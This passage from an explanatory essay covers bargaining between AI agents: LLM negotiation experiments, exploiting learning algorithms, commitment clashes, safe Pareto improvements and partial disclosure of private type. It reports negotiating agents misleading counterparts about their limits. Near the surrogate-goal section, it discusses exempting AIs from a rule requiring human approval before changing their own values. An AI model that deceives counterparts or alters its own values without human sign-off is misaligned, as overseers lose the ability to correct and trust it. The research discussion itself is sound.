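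A buyer and a seller bargained over a cheap product such as a kilogram of rice. In each of up to six rounds, both named a price at the same time and sent a message. They traded at the average of the two prices once the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's. There were four conditions: both sides knew both price limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. Five models bargained with copies of themselves, 80 times in each condition. The table gives the average share of the available gains, counting failed negotiations as zero.

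| Model | Buyer, both know | Buyer, only the seller knows | Seller, both know | Seller, only the buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% | 70.1% | 48.1% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4% | 69.4% | 43.6% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 66.1% | 45.5% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 59.2% | 49.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.1% | 58.3% | 42.6% | 64.3% |

The uninformed side got more than half of the gains in all ten cases, and more than the same role got when both sides were informed. When neither side knew the other's limit, the split was close to even for three of the models and favoured the seller for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B.

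Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this largely to opening offers. A buyer who knows only that the seller's limit for the rice is between $1.20 and $2.10 tends to open near the bottom of that range. If the true limit is $1.80, an opening bid of $1.40 is below what the seller can accept. Uninformed buyers opened beyond the seller's true limit in 66 percent of negotiations, and uninformed sellers opened beyond the buyer's in 71 percent. When both sides were informed, agents did so only 5 to 7 percent of the time. The uninformed agents then conceded more than informed ones, but they had started from such extreme offers that they still came out ahead. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the agents' ignorance to a commitment to a tough position, citing the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness in bargaining can be a strength.

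The informed agents also opened less aggressively and conceded more than agents did when both sides were informed. They ended up asking for 13 percent less of the gains as sellers and 21 percent less as buyers. They often misled the other side about their own limits, but this did not get them better prices. When the experimenters removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, uninformed buyers lost about half their advantage and uninformed sellers kept nearly all of theirs, so most of the effect came from the offers.

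The setup favored uninformed agents. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal was always possible, and at least 97.5 percent of the negotiations ended in one. An extreme opening offer therefore carried little risk, whereas A's low offer is risky because B might be tough. The study also used only one bargaining procedure and one way of setting the price ranges, and no model negotiated against a different model.

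Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar failure with a different kind of information. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, and some received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. When only the seller had a list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one. The sellers identified the buyer's priorities early and accurately in their reasoning, but they used the list to accommodate the buyer without demanding enough in return. Informed buyers did somewhat better than uninformed ones, so the result is less one-sided than Miceli-Barone's. The final terms were much more closely related to the first price named than to the agents' preferences. Bergemann and colleagues likewise found that the model with the largest share of the gains opened far from its own limit and conceded gradually.

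These results probably reflect how developers have trained current models more than the value of information. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a buyer that knew both limits while the seller did not. Training shifted the price in its favour by about 45 percent of the available gains. The price also shifted by about 30 percent when both sides were informed, so much of the improvement came from tougher bargaining in general. Before training, the model had also not shown the reversal clearly. Still, together with *Learning to Sell*, the result suggests that an agent trained for profit would exploit a soft B's type much as the theory predicts.

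### Keeping a type secret when the algorithm is public

An agent whose algorithm is known can still try to keep its type secret. This is difficult in repeated dealings, because the agent's choices gradually reveal what it wants. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) studies a buyer that leaves its decisions to a learning algorithm. The seller knows the algorithm and how likely each possible valuation is, but not the buyer's actual valuation. The buyer does not know whether the seller's terms are fixed or respond to its past choices.

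For example, suppose a product is worth 10 to the buyer with probability 0.3 and 4 with probability 0.7. A seller that had to set one permanent price would charge 4, since it would earn 4 per round, compared with an average of 3 if it charged 10. A buyer that values the product at 10 would then keep a surplus of 6. But a seller that can change its price could charge 7 for a while. A buyer using a standard learning algorithm will soon buy regularly if the product is worth 10 to it and stop buying if it is worth 4. The seller can then raise the price to just under 10 or lower it to just under 4, and the buyer keeps almost nothing.

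Okumura proves that this can happen to every algorithm with "no external regret", a common standard for learning algorithms. An algorithm meets the standard if, in the long run, it does at least as well as it would have done by repeating any one action at the prices it faced. The standard treats those prices as fixed, but here the seller chose them in response to the algorithm's behaviour. Some other common algorithms settle on one action after an early trial period and then ignore the alternatives, so the seller can raise the price once they have settled.

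The algorithms that Okumura proposes protect the buyer in three steps:

1. Try every action equally often, on a schedule that does not depend on the valuation, and record the average terms.
2. Use the recorded terms to find the best action for the buyer's valuation, and keep choosing it.
3. Keep checking the terms, and stop trading for good if they drift further from the record than chance would explain.

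The seller therefore has to set its terms before the buyer's choices reveal anything, and it loses all future sales if it later worsens those terms. In the example, its best option is to charge 4 throughout, so the high-value buyer keeps its 6. The more refined of Okumura's two algorithms also learns nearly as fast as possible when the seller's terms are fixed, so the buyer gives up little for this protection.

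The algorithm preserves only the rent that the buyer would have kept from a seller that knew only the probabilities. If the high valuation had a probability of 0.5, the seller would charge 10 from the start, leaving no rent to protect. Okumura shows that no algorithm that learns well against fixed terms can guarantee more in one situation without guaranteeing less in another. In the running example, the corresponding rent is the soft type's 15.

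The results also assume a very long series of trades and that the buyer's valuation is stored where the seller cannot read it. The buyer benefits from making its algorithm public, because the seller has to know that the algorithm really will stop trading.

### The incentive to become harder to read

An agent in B's position would therefore want others to be able to read its commitments easily but not its type at all. Kovařík and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that Bob might obscure his robot's design if his interests opposed Alice's, but might make it easier to understand, or even subsidise her analysis, if he wanted her trust. A subsidy could not make her analysis completely free, because she would be tempted to keep some of the money and do the analysis less carefully.

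Hiding a type and uncovering it both cost money. In the running example, a developer that does not yet know its system's type would pay up to 6 to keep A from reading it, and A would pay up to 12 to read it. Inspection adds only 6 to their combined payoff, so if together they spend more than that on hiding and searching, their total is lower than if inspection had been impossible.

Letting B inspect A in return would not restore a soft B's rent, because B already knows A's cost of fighting and would learn nothing useful about A's type. Equal access compensates B only if A also has valuable private information, or if the two agents often swap roles and so share what inspection adds to their combined payoff.

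Whether cooperation requires inspection in both directions depends on who is tempted to cheat. One-way simulation was enough for Alice because only Bobble could gain by cheating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can gain by cheating, and a simulator that sees that its counterpart will cooperate does best to defect, so each player must be able to inspect the other.

If B worries that A will exploit B's type, B needs A to commit to a division before the inspection, as in conditional disclosure. B does not need to see A's private facts. A human in A's position could make this commitment through an enforceable contract, even though B, an AI agent, cannot read the human's mind.

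## Incompatible demands between agents that can read each other

One agent's commitment to a division prevents a fight only if the other will accept that division. Agents that know all of each other's payoffs still have to settle on one of the many divisions the folk theorem allows.

Suppose A and a soft B must each lock in a demand for either 40 or 60 before seeing the other's demand. If A demands 40, it gets 40 whatever B does. If A demands 60, it gets 60 when B demands 40, but when B also demands 60, they fight and A gets only 30. A therefore does better to demand 60 if it thinks the chance that B will demand 40 is above one third. A soft B gets only 10 from a fight, so it does better to demand 60 only if it thinks the chance that A will demand 40 is above 60 percent. If both are that optimistic, both demand 60 and they fight. Each knew the other's costs and chance of winning, but misjudged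 what the other would demand.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, describes a similar case. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, but neither can immediately verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand during the delay. Each can then read the other's commitment, but neither can withdraw its own.

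### Why an agent might not look first

An AI could avoid this by reading the other's commitment before making its own. In *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), DiGiovanni explains why it might prefer not to. Suppose B can read A's program on a trusted server before choosing its own. A can add a clause that demands more if B has looked, because an agent that looks first probably intends to adapt to what it finds. Looking then lets B avoid a fight, but probably gets it a worse deal than it might get by committing blindly and risking one.

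B could instead commit blindly to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash. But A could respond by demanding more from any program that backs down. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni describes a program that demands everything if it can prove that its counterpart would eventually give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. The Center on Long-Term Risk agenda makes the same point about the two AIs that demand 60 percent. Each could promise to drop its demand on finding an incompatible one, but might refuse for fear of inviting high demands.

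DiGiovanni argues that two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice and still differ in how they model the situation or in what evidence about the other they find most telling. This weakens the hope that advanced AIs will all reason alike, so that each can choose a fair split and expect the other to do the same. Past behaviour may not settle the matter either, because an AI's record may come from disputes with much lower stakes, and it is unclear how to extrapolate from them to a conflict over something vital.

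DiGiovanni argues that knowing the other side's payoffs and being able to make credible commitments does not guarantee compatible demands, but does not conclude that clashes are inevitable or that risking one is always rational. How often clashes would happen depends on what AIs believe about each other, and there is little evidence about that yet.

### Better verification can make demands harder

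Transparency could also make clashes more likely. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, cite a 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues for the concern that aggressive commitments become more credible, and so more attractive, when agents can read each other's decision procedures. For example, B's rule to refuse anything below 69 helps B only if A can read it. If B adopts the rule while A commits to offering no more than 25, they fight whatever B's type is, instead of only when B is tough.

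On the other hand, agents that can verify a threat can also verify a promise to limit the damage if demands clash. An agent could keep its hard demand but promise to replace a real fight with something less destructive if its counterpart has made a matching promise. Unlike a promise to back down, this need not give the counterpart a larger share for demanding more. Whether verification helps overall may therefore depend on which commitments AIs learn to make first. The agenda is meant to speed up work on cooperative commitments.

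### Improving a game without predicting how it will end

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for players who hand a game over to representatives. The players trust their representatives to play well but cannot say how likely any particular move is, so they look for new instructions that help everyone however the representatives would otherwise have played.

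The game of Chicken shows why this is useful. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with Player 1's first:

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The players could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 3. But if each player expects to dare while the other swerves, it expects 5 and rejects the coin toss. Asking the players what they expect may not help, since each has reason to claim that it will dare.

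Now suppose the players can replace every payoff with half of it plus 2.5:

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

The change makes no outcome worse for either player and makes most outcomes better. It also keeps each player's payoffs in the same order and proportions, so both have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players would therefore play the new game as they would have played the old one. If so, both can accept the change without agreeing on who would have won.

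To produce these payoffs, the players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and reveal their choices at the same time, having committed beforehand to what they will do for each combination of choices. The extra value comes from another move, "concede", which is open only to Player 2 and gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede without a payment, because swerving always gives Player 2 a higher payoff. But if only Player 1 has written "dare", Player 2 can concede and receive a payment of 3 from Player 1, which leaves Player 1 with 5 and Player 2 with 3. If both have written "dare", a lottery decides whether they both actually dare or both swerve.

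### Honouring a simulated fight

The agenda applies this idea to conflict. Two agents bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war and abide by the result instead of fighting. Single combat between champions is a historical precedent. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes a simple version in which a lottery gives each side the territory with the probability that it would have won the war.

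A and B need only a coin toss, because both know that each wins half the time. A still offers 25. If B is tough, it still refuses, and the winner of the toss takes the whole 100, so each expects 50. A's average payoff rises from 66 to 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70, and a tough B's rises from 40 to 50.

| | A | Tough B | Medium B | Soft B | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque bargaining | 66 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 28 |
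| Simulated fight, each type answers as before | 70 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| Simulated fight, every type refuses | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If every type answers as before, nobody loses and A learns nothing about B that it could use to lower its offer. A's share of the gains falls from 86 to 83 percent. DiGiovanni says schemes like this preserve bargaining power, meaning that each side makes the same demands as before, though the shares can still change a little.

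The difficulty is in the last row. A medium or soft B accepted 25 because refusing meant a damaging fight. If refusing leads instead to a coin toss worth 50, both types do better by refusing. A then gets 50 no matter how low its offer is, and it would have to offer at least 50 to be sure of a deal. A gets 66 from opaque bargaining, so it would reject the scheme, and the fights with tough types would continue.

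A would therefore join only if B's willingness to refuse did not depend on whether A had joined. The agenda calls this participation independence, meaning that an agent makes the same demands as it would if its counterpart had not taken part. In the example, B's program would have to decide whether to accept 25 as though refusing would lead to a real fight. If the program meets this condition, A cannot lose by joining, because B makes the same demands either way and any fight does A less harm.

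Participation independence protects A only against changes that B makes in response to A's choice. Suppose a soft B expects A to join and commits in advance to refusing 25 whether A joins or not. This commitment satisfies participation independence. A does better to join, since a simulated fight gives it 50 and a real one 30, but it ends up with less than the 66 it would have had if nobody had thought of the scheme.

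Some researchers therefore want a stronger condition, foreknowledge independence, which requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made had it known from the start that its counterpart would not take part. The soft B violates this condition, because it would have accepted 25 had it known that A would stay out. A may be unable to detect this, however, since a tough B would have refused anyway. B would have to prove its cost of fighting when it refused, perhaps through conditional disclosure. The agenda leaves open whether the stronger condition is necessary. One argument for it is that an agent that raises its demands because it counts on a harmless fallback will get into more real fights with AIs that never join such schemes.

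The fallback could tempt A to bargain harder too. If each type answers as before, offering 10 now gives A 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66, compared with 54 when fights were real. That is still less than the 70 it gets by offering 25, so A has no reason to lower its offer here.

### Giving the savings to an outsider

Refusing becomes attractive because the agents keep what they save by not fighting. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose avoiding this by having the agents sell the savings in advance. An outside investor pays a fixed price for a contract for whatever a clash would have destroyed, and the agents divide the price.

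In the running example, A and a tough B would toss the coin and then pay the investor 20 and 10, the amounts a fight would have cost them. This would leave them with the same average payoffs as a fight, 30 and 40. The contract pays the investor 30 with probability 0.2, so it is worth 6 on average. If the investor pays 6 for it and the agents split that equally, A's average payoff rises to 69 and each type of B gets 3 more than under opaque bargaining. A soft B has no new reason to refuse, because it would then have to pay the investor 40. But this works only if B has to prove its cost of fighting after refusing. Otherwise a soft B could claim to be tough and pay only 10.

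The players also have to sell the contract before making any other commitments, because otherwise they could raise its price by committing to strategies that make a clash more likely.

### Programs that renegotiate

A simulated fight helps only if both agents choose to use it. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask when each would do so on its own initiative, given uncertain and possibly mistaken beliefs about the other's program. They start with what they call a renegotiation program. It contains a default program, which is whatever the agent would have used anyway, and works as follows:

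1. Check whether the counterpart also uses a renegotiation program. If not, follow the default program.
2. If so, work out what would happen if the two default programs met.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, carry out the improvement. Otherwise, do what the default program would have done.

In one example from the agenda, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands 50 percent of the influence over those values. The other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands. But if the demands clash, both propose that each attempt a takeover without any doomsday device, which is still a conflict but a less destructive one.

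The programs do nothing unless their proposals match. One side might want a lottery based on each side's chance of winning, while the other insists on even odds. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem for safe Pareto improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found signs of it when they tested several kinds of improvement on randomly generated games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting the players pay each other made improvements available more often and increased the gains. But it also tended to make agreeing on one harder, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

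DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, which they illustrate with two AI assistants that have to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Player 1 and 1 to Player 2, Slot 2 is worth the reverse, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both players get 0. Suppose each player thinks the other's program will probably insist on its favourite slot unless it meets a program that never yields. Each player's best response is then to use a program that never yields, so both get 0 even though each program can read the other.

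In the improved version, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept in place of a failed meeting. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other. Player 1 could accept Slot 1, its favourite, and Slot 3. Listing Slot 3 gives Player 2 little reason to hold out, because Player 2 gets a payoff of 1 from Slot 3, the same as it would get by accepting Slot 1. If both players list Slot 3, each is guaranteed at least 1.

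Each program's set can depend on the other's program. If Player 1 listed Slot 3 unconditionally, the shared rule might pick it even when Player 2 would have accepted an outcome Player 1 preferred.

Each player can modify any program it was considering so that, given its beliefs, it expects to do at least as well. An agreement is efficient if no alternative would help one player without hurting the other. If both players make the modification, each does at least as well as in the efficient agreement it likes least, even if they disagree about what is fair. Because a player may be indifferent about making the modification, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an indifferent player makes it. They prove that no higher guarantee holds in general. A fallback that gave the other player more than it would get by conceding could encourage that player to hold out.

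This guarantee protects agents against disasters, but not against every damaging fight. In the running example, one efficient agreement gives A everything and another gives B everything, so the guaranteed minimum is 0 for both. Even a soft B expects 10 from a fight, so the theorem does not rule out the fight between A and a tough B. The guarantee matters when fighting is worse than complete surrender. *Update for readers*, a longer version of the post by Macé and colleagues, gives the example of two nations that can divide a territory worth 100 or wage a war that costs each 50. The programs guarantee each nation at least the 0 it would get by giving up the whole territory.

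The theorem also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, but A does not know the other player's. Macé and colleagues think conditional disclosure would make it straightforward to extend the result to cases with private information.

### The assumptions in doubt

The agenda identifies three assumptions behind the result that need more work.

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the agents choose their programs independently, but an AI that can announce its commitment first might try to influence the other's choice. According to the agenda, unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but the researchers still have to check that result.

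The result also requires each agent to be certain that others will not bargain harder against it just because it is willing to renegotiate. The argument for this belief is that a counterpart would gain nothing by doing so. If A offers a fallback only to agents that do not raise their demands in response, B would lose the fallback by raising its own. But B might ignore this condition and follow a cruder rule, such as demanding more from any agent that uses safe Pareto improvements, because it fears that a more responsive rule would make it exploitable.

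The published program also has a flaw, which the researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out. It offers its fallback even to a counterpart that has become more demanding because of the offer. In the scheduling example, suppose Player 2 would have accepted Slot 1 to avoid getting nothing. Once Player 1 is sure to accept Slot 3, Player 2 can strike Slot 1 from its own list without losing anything, since Slot 3 also gives it 1, and it might even get Slot 2. Player 1 could then end up with 1 instead of 3, and would regret having offered the fallback. In a note added to *Update for readers*, one of the paper's authors called the original argument "pretty questionable" and sketched a repair that offers the fallback only if the counterpart has not become more demanding. The agenda still lists this as something to confirm, so the theorem follows from its assumptions about beliefs, but the case for those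 assumptions is incomplete.

The remaining assumption is that agents can verify each other's counterfactual behaviour. To know that B is not exploiting the scheme, A has to know what B would have demanded if A had stayed out of it. A cannot learn this by watching B bargain, because A did not stay out. If B is a renegotiation program, A can check, because the program contains its default program, which A can read and run. If B is a large neural network, A may have no way to check.

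One way around this may be a surrogate goal. Before bargaining, B gives its successor a new goal, such as preventing some harmless event, and makes it care about this slightly more than about B's original goal. If the successor gives in to threats against the new goal just as readily, a threatener has reason to target that goal instead. If the threatener then carries out its threat, B's original interests do not suffer. A counterpart might only have to verify the change of goals, without working out what B would have done in other circumstances, but whether that is enough is an open question. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* takes another approach, using promises that the players can check afterwards, such as a promise to act on what they wrote down.

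Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, an agent that knows threats will soon no longer harm it might set its demands too high. The agenda says that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without prompting, but warns that early systems or their developers could rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached, and describes the added risk as minimal. But the AI would then have to decide for itself whether a change qualified, and the original rule was meant to leave that kind of decision to humans.

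The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models make irreversible commitments without considering such alternatives. In its researchers' experience, the models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material.

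## Revealing only part of what an agent knows

In the running example, A and a tough B fight because A cannot tell a tough B from the other types. They could avoid the fight if B could prove whether it is tough, without revealing its code or its exact cost of fighting. Proving a coarse fact about one's type without revealing the type itself is called partial disclosure.

If B proves that it is tough, A offers 40, since a deal gives A 60 and a fight only 30. If B shows no proof, A concludes that B is medium or soft, with equal probability. A is then certain to get 75 if it offers 25, while offering 10 gets it either 90 or 30, an average of 60. So A offers 25, and nobody fights. A's average payoff rises from 66 to 72, and the tough, medium and soft types of B still get 40, 25 and 25.

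Only a tough B can produce the proof, but it gets 40 whether it settles or fights, so it would not produce the proof if doing so cost it anything. A could solve this by committing beforehand to pay 41 for the proof. A tough B would then gain 1, and A would still average 71.8. The commitment is necessary because A would otherwise offer only 40 after seeing the proof.

Conditional disclosure led to the same payoffs of 72 and 28, but A had to commit to a whole division first. With the coarse certificate, A never learns whether B is medium or soft, so it has less to exploit. The certificate also prevents unraveling, because a medium B cannot distinguish itself from a soft one. The soft type therefore keeps its rent of 15.

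### When the certificate fails

A offers 25 to a B without a certificate only if enough of these Bs are medium. By offering 10 instead, A gains 15 when B is soft and loses 45 when B is medium. So if more than three quarters of these Bs are soft, A offers 10 and fights the medium ones.

The table shows how the same certificate works with different probabilities, assuming that every tough B uses it.

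| Chance of tough / medium / soft | Fights without the certificate | A and B without it | Fights with the certificate | A and B with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.4 | tough | 66 and 28 | none | 72 and 28 |
| 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.7 | tough and medium | 72 and 17.5 | medium | 78 and 17.5 |
| 0.5 / 0.25 / 0.25 | none | 60 and 40 | none | 67.5 and 32.5 |
| 0.5 / 0.1 / 0.4 | none | 60 and 40 | medium | 69 and 26.5 |

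In the last row, the certificate causes fights that opaque bargaining would have avoided. Without it, A offers everyone 40 because half of all Bs are tough. Once some tough Bs have identified themselves, most of the rest are soft, so A no longer has a reason to offer them 40.

When B is soft with probability 0.7, a different certificate works better. Suppose B can prove that a fight would cost it at most 25, which is true of both tough and medium types. Two thirds of the Bs with this certificate are tough, so A offers 40 to every B that has it and 10 to the others, who are all soft. Nobody fights, A averages 81, and a medium B gets 40 instead of 25. No type is worse off than under opaque bargaining. The designer of such a certificate therefore has to know roughly how common each type is.

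### Why a vague proof can help both sides

*Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions* (Glode, Opp and Zhang, 2018) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a seller makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer to a buyer, and only the buyer has private information. Before learning its own value for the good, the buyer decides what kind of evidence the seller will receive, and it cannot falsify that evidence later.

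Suppose the good is worth $60 to the seller and anything from $100 to $200 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. The seller does best to charge $130, so it loses the sale 30 percent of the time. If the buyer proves whether its value is above or below $130, the seller still charges $130 when the value is above that but only $100 when it is below, and every buyer accepts. The buyer's average gain rises from $24.50 to $29, and the seller's from $49 to $61.

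The price for the high group stays at $130 because buyers who value the item at less than that were refusing to buy anyway, so removing them doesn't change what the seller should charge the rest. A seller that knows it faces one of the removed buyers would sell nothing at $130, so it lowers its price, and both sides gain from the new sales. If the lower price is still too high for some buyers in the low group, the buyer can split that group again. Every worthwhile trade therefore happens under the buyer's best plan. That plan never reveals everything, because the seller would then charge each buyer its full value.

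The toughness certificate works the same way, since a tough B was going to refuse A's offer of 25 anyway. A tough B gains nothing from the certificate only because all tough Bs have the same reservation value, and A offers exactly that amount. If their payoffs from a fight ranged evenly from 38 to 42, A would offer all of them 42, and nearly all of them would gain.

Glode and colleagues also show that a buyer should disclose nothing if every worthwhile trade already happens, as in the last two rows of the table. They suggest that their theory may help explain why credit rating agencies such as Moody's Analytics publish coarse grades when the companies they rate pay, but provide continuous scores when investors pay.

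All this depends on the uninformed side making the offer. If the informed side sets the price, it can profit without hiding anything, and the classic result that it reveals everything can hold again.

### Choosing what to prove

A developer might choose its system's evidence before knowing the system's type, but an agent that already knows its type may choose differently. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) studies consumers who decide what to prove to a seller after learning what a product is worth to them.

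With a single seller, they find that a consumer never gains from evidence that reveals either everything or nothing. A consumer who reveals everything pays exactly what the product is worth to them, so anyone who would gain by buying at the price for silent customers stays silent. The seller set its original price with these people in mind, so it has no reason to charge them less. In some equilibria, every consumer does worse than if no evidence existed.

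Consumers can gain if they can prove that their value for a product lies in a certain range. Suppose values are spread evenly from $0 to $100 and the product costs nothing to make. Without evidence, the seller charges $50. If consumers can prove that their value is between $50 and $100, between $25 and $50, between $12.50 and $25, and so on, the seller does best by charging the lowest value in each range, so everyone buys. The average consumer's gain rises from $12.50 to about $16.67, and the seller's average profit per consumer rises from $25 to about $33.33. A consumer with a value of $80 cannot prove that they belong in a lower range, and gains nothing by staying silent if the seller then assumes a value of $100.

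Competition makes simpler evidence useful. Ali and colleagues show that when several sellers offer different products, all-or-nothing evidence can benefit every type of consumer, provided that tastes are spread symmetrically and not too many are extreme. Consumers who are nearly indifferent between two sellers prove it, which makes the sellers compete harder for them. Those who strongly prefer one seller disclose nothing, and still pay less than they would if nobody could disclose. An AI agent with several possible partners may therefore lose less by being open than B, which can deal only with A, but it must be able to show its evidence to some partners and hide it from others.

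### How far information can move the gains

*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) works out the possible outcomes when a single seller learns more about its customers. Customers on average do no worse than they would without buying, the seller does at least as well as it would without the extra information, and their combined gains cannot exceed what all worthwhile trades would create. Every outcome within these three limits can result from some pattern of information.

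The running example has the same structure, with A as the seller. Depending on what A learns about B, their average payoffs could be any pair in which A gets at least 66, B gets at least 22, and the total is at most 100. The best of these outcomes for B gives it 34 and leaves A with 66. It requires an intermediary that knows B's type and sorts B into one of two groups:

- **High-offer group.** This contains every tough B, and also half of the medium and soft ones, which the intermediary picks by tossing a coin. The three types are then equally common, so A gets an average of 60 whether it offers 40 or 25, and is willing to offer 40.
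- **Low-offer group.** This contains the remaining medium and soft Bs in equal numbers, and A offers them 25.

| What A learns | B's average payoff if tough / medium / soft | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 40 / 25 / 25 | 66 | 28 |
| whether B is tough | 40 / 25 / 25 | 72 | 28 |
| B's exact type | 40 / 25 / 10 | 78 | 22 |
| B's group, after the coin toss | 40 / 32.5 / 32.5 | 66 | 34 |

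B gets all of the 6 that opaque bargaining wastes, and A gains nothing, so A has no reason to pay for this kind of inspection. A and B could share the 6 if the intermediary put fewer medium and soft Bs in the high-offer group. But other groupings are much worse. In the worst outcome, A gets 66, B gets 22, and fights destroy 12, twice as much as when A knows nothing.

In a 2013 version of their paper, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris point out a problem that the coin toss creates. Two soft Bs can end up in different groups, and the one that gets 25 would rather be in the group that gets 40. B would therefore have reason to lie if the intermediary had to ask for its type, and if B could pick its own certificate, every medium and soft B would pick the better one.

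*From Design to Disclosure* shows how agents could nearly always do without the intermediary. Its main theorem assumes that types vary continuously, so small differences between types can replace the coin toss. For example, if the cost of fighting varied slightly among soft Bs, the high-offer group could consist of those whose cost had an even third decimal digit. Bs with an odd digit could not prove that they belonged there. If A also assumes that any unexpected proof, or silence, comes from the softest type that could have sent it, no B gains by departing from the plan.

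The theorem has two other main assumptions. The first is that an agent never strictly gains by revealing its exact type, which is true of B because A would then offer only B's reservation value. The second is that for every possible message, there is a worst type to be mistaken for, which for B is the softest type. The paper shows that the theorem also applies without money, as when two politicians bargain over a policy that one of them can veto.

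Some of the resulting equilibria are wasteful. With a single seller, the paper rules these out by assuming that agents prefer to tell the truth when it doesn't make them worse off, but almost any division of the gains is still possible.

Agents can also keep some facts private if their counterpart has only a few possible responses. In an example from *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026), a buyer will take a seller's expensive bundle only if its expected quality is at least 0.75, and quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A seller that profits only from the bundle would sell it a quarter of the time if it always revealed the exact quality. If it instead proves only that quality is above 0.5 whenever that is true, expected quality is 0.75 and it sells twice as often. A seller with a higher-quality product gains nothing by proving more, because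 the buyer cannot buy more than one bundle. An agent facing a bargainer like A, which can adjust its offer in small steps, cannot rely on this to keep facts private.

### Mediators who blur what they pass on

So far, only B has had a secret, and it has been able to prove what it says. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies disputes in which each side privately knows its own strength and cannot prove it. Each side reports to a mediator in confidence. The mediator then either quits, in which case the two sides fight, or recommends a division, which either side may reject.

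Suppose two sides contest 100 and a war would destroy 20. Each is strong or weak with equal probability. Two sides of equal strength would each expect 40 from a war, while a strong side would expect 64 against a weak one. A strong side that knows nothing about its opponent expects 52 and would therefore reject an even split. For these numbers, the model's best plan is as follows:

- If both sides report that they are weak, the mediator recommends an even split.
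- If only one reports that it is strong, the mediator recommends giving it 64 about 69 percent of the time, and an even split otherwise.
- If both report that they are strong, the mediator recommends an even split three times in seven and otherwise quits.

A strong side that receives a recommendation to split evenly does not know whether its opponent is strong or weak. Given the mediator's plan, there is about a 42 percent chance that the opponent is weak, so the strong side expects exactly 50 from a war and is willing to accept the split. If the mediator had revealed that the opponent was weak, the strong side would have insisted on at least 64.

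Under this plan, one dispute in seven ends in war. Hörner and colleagues prove that an arbitrator who could impose a settlement could do no better if it also had to rely on what the two sides told it. These wars discourage weak sides from claiming to be strong, so the mediator must sometimes quit even though it knows both sides would do better to settle. If it cannot commit to this, mediation may be no more effective than direct talks. Verified reports would make these wars unnecessary, because a weak side could no longer pose as a strong one.

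The mediator's vagueness helps because each side's strength affects what the other can expect from a war. But in the running example, B's cost of fighting doesn't affect what A gets from a fight. Hörner and colleagues note that Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found confidential mediation no better than direct talks when the private fact is the cost of war. So a mediator that only passed on B's unverified word would probably do little for A and B. One that could check B's type could sort Bs into groups as above.

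### Coarse and exact information among language models

The theory assumes that A always makes the best offer given what it knows. Erdogan and colleagues tested how ten language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI use coarse and exact information. In the main experiments, each model dealt with copies of itself and tried to maximise its own gain. The experimenters gave the agents one of three levels of information in three kinds of market.

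| Market | Minimal information | Coarse information adds | Exact information adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents exchange goods | own values | which goods the other prefers | the other's values |
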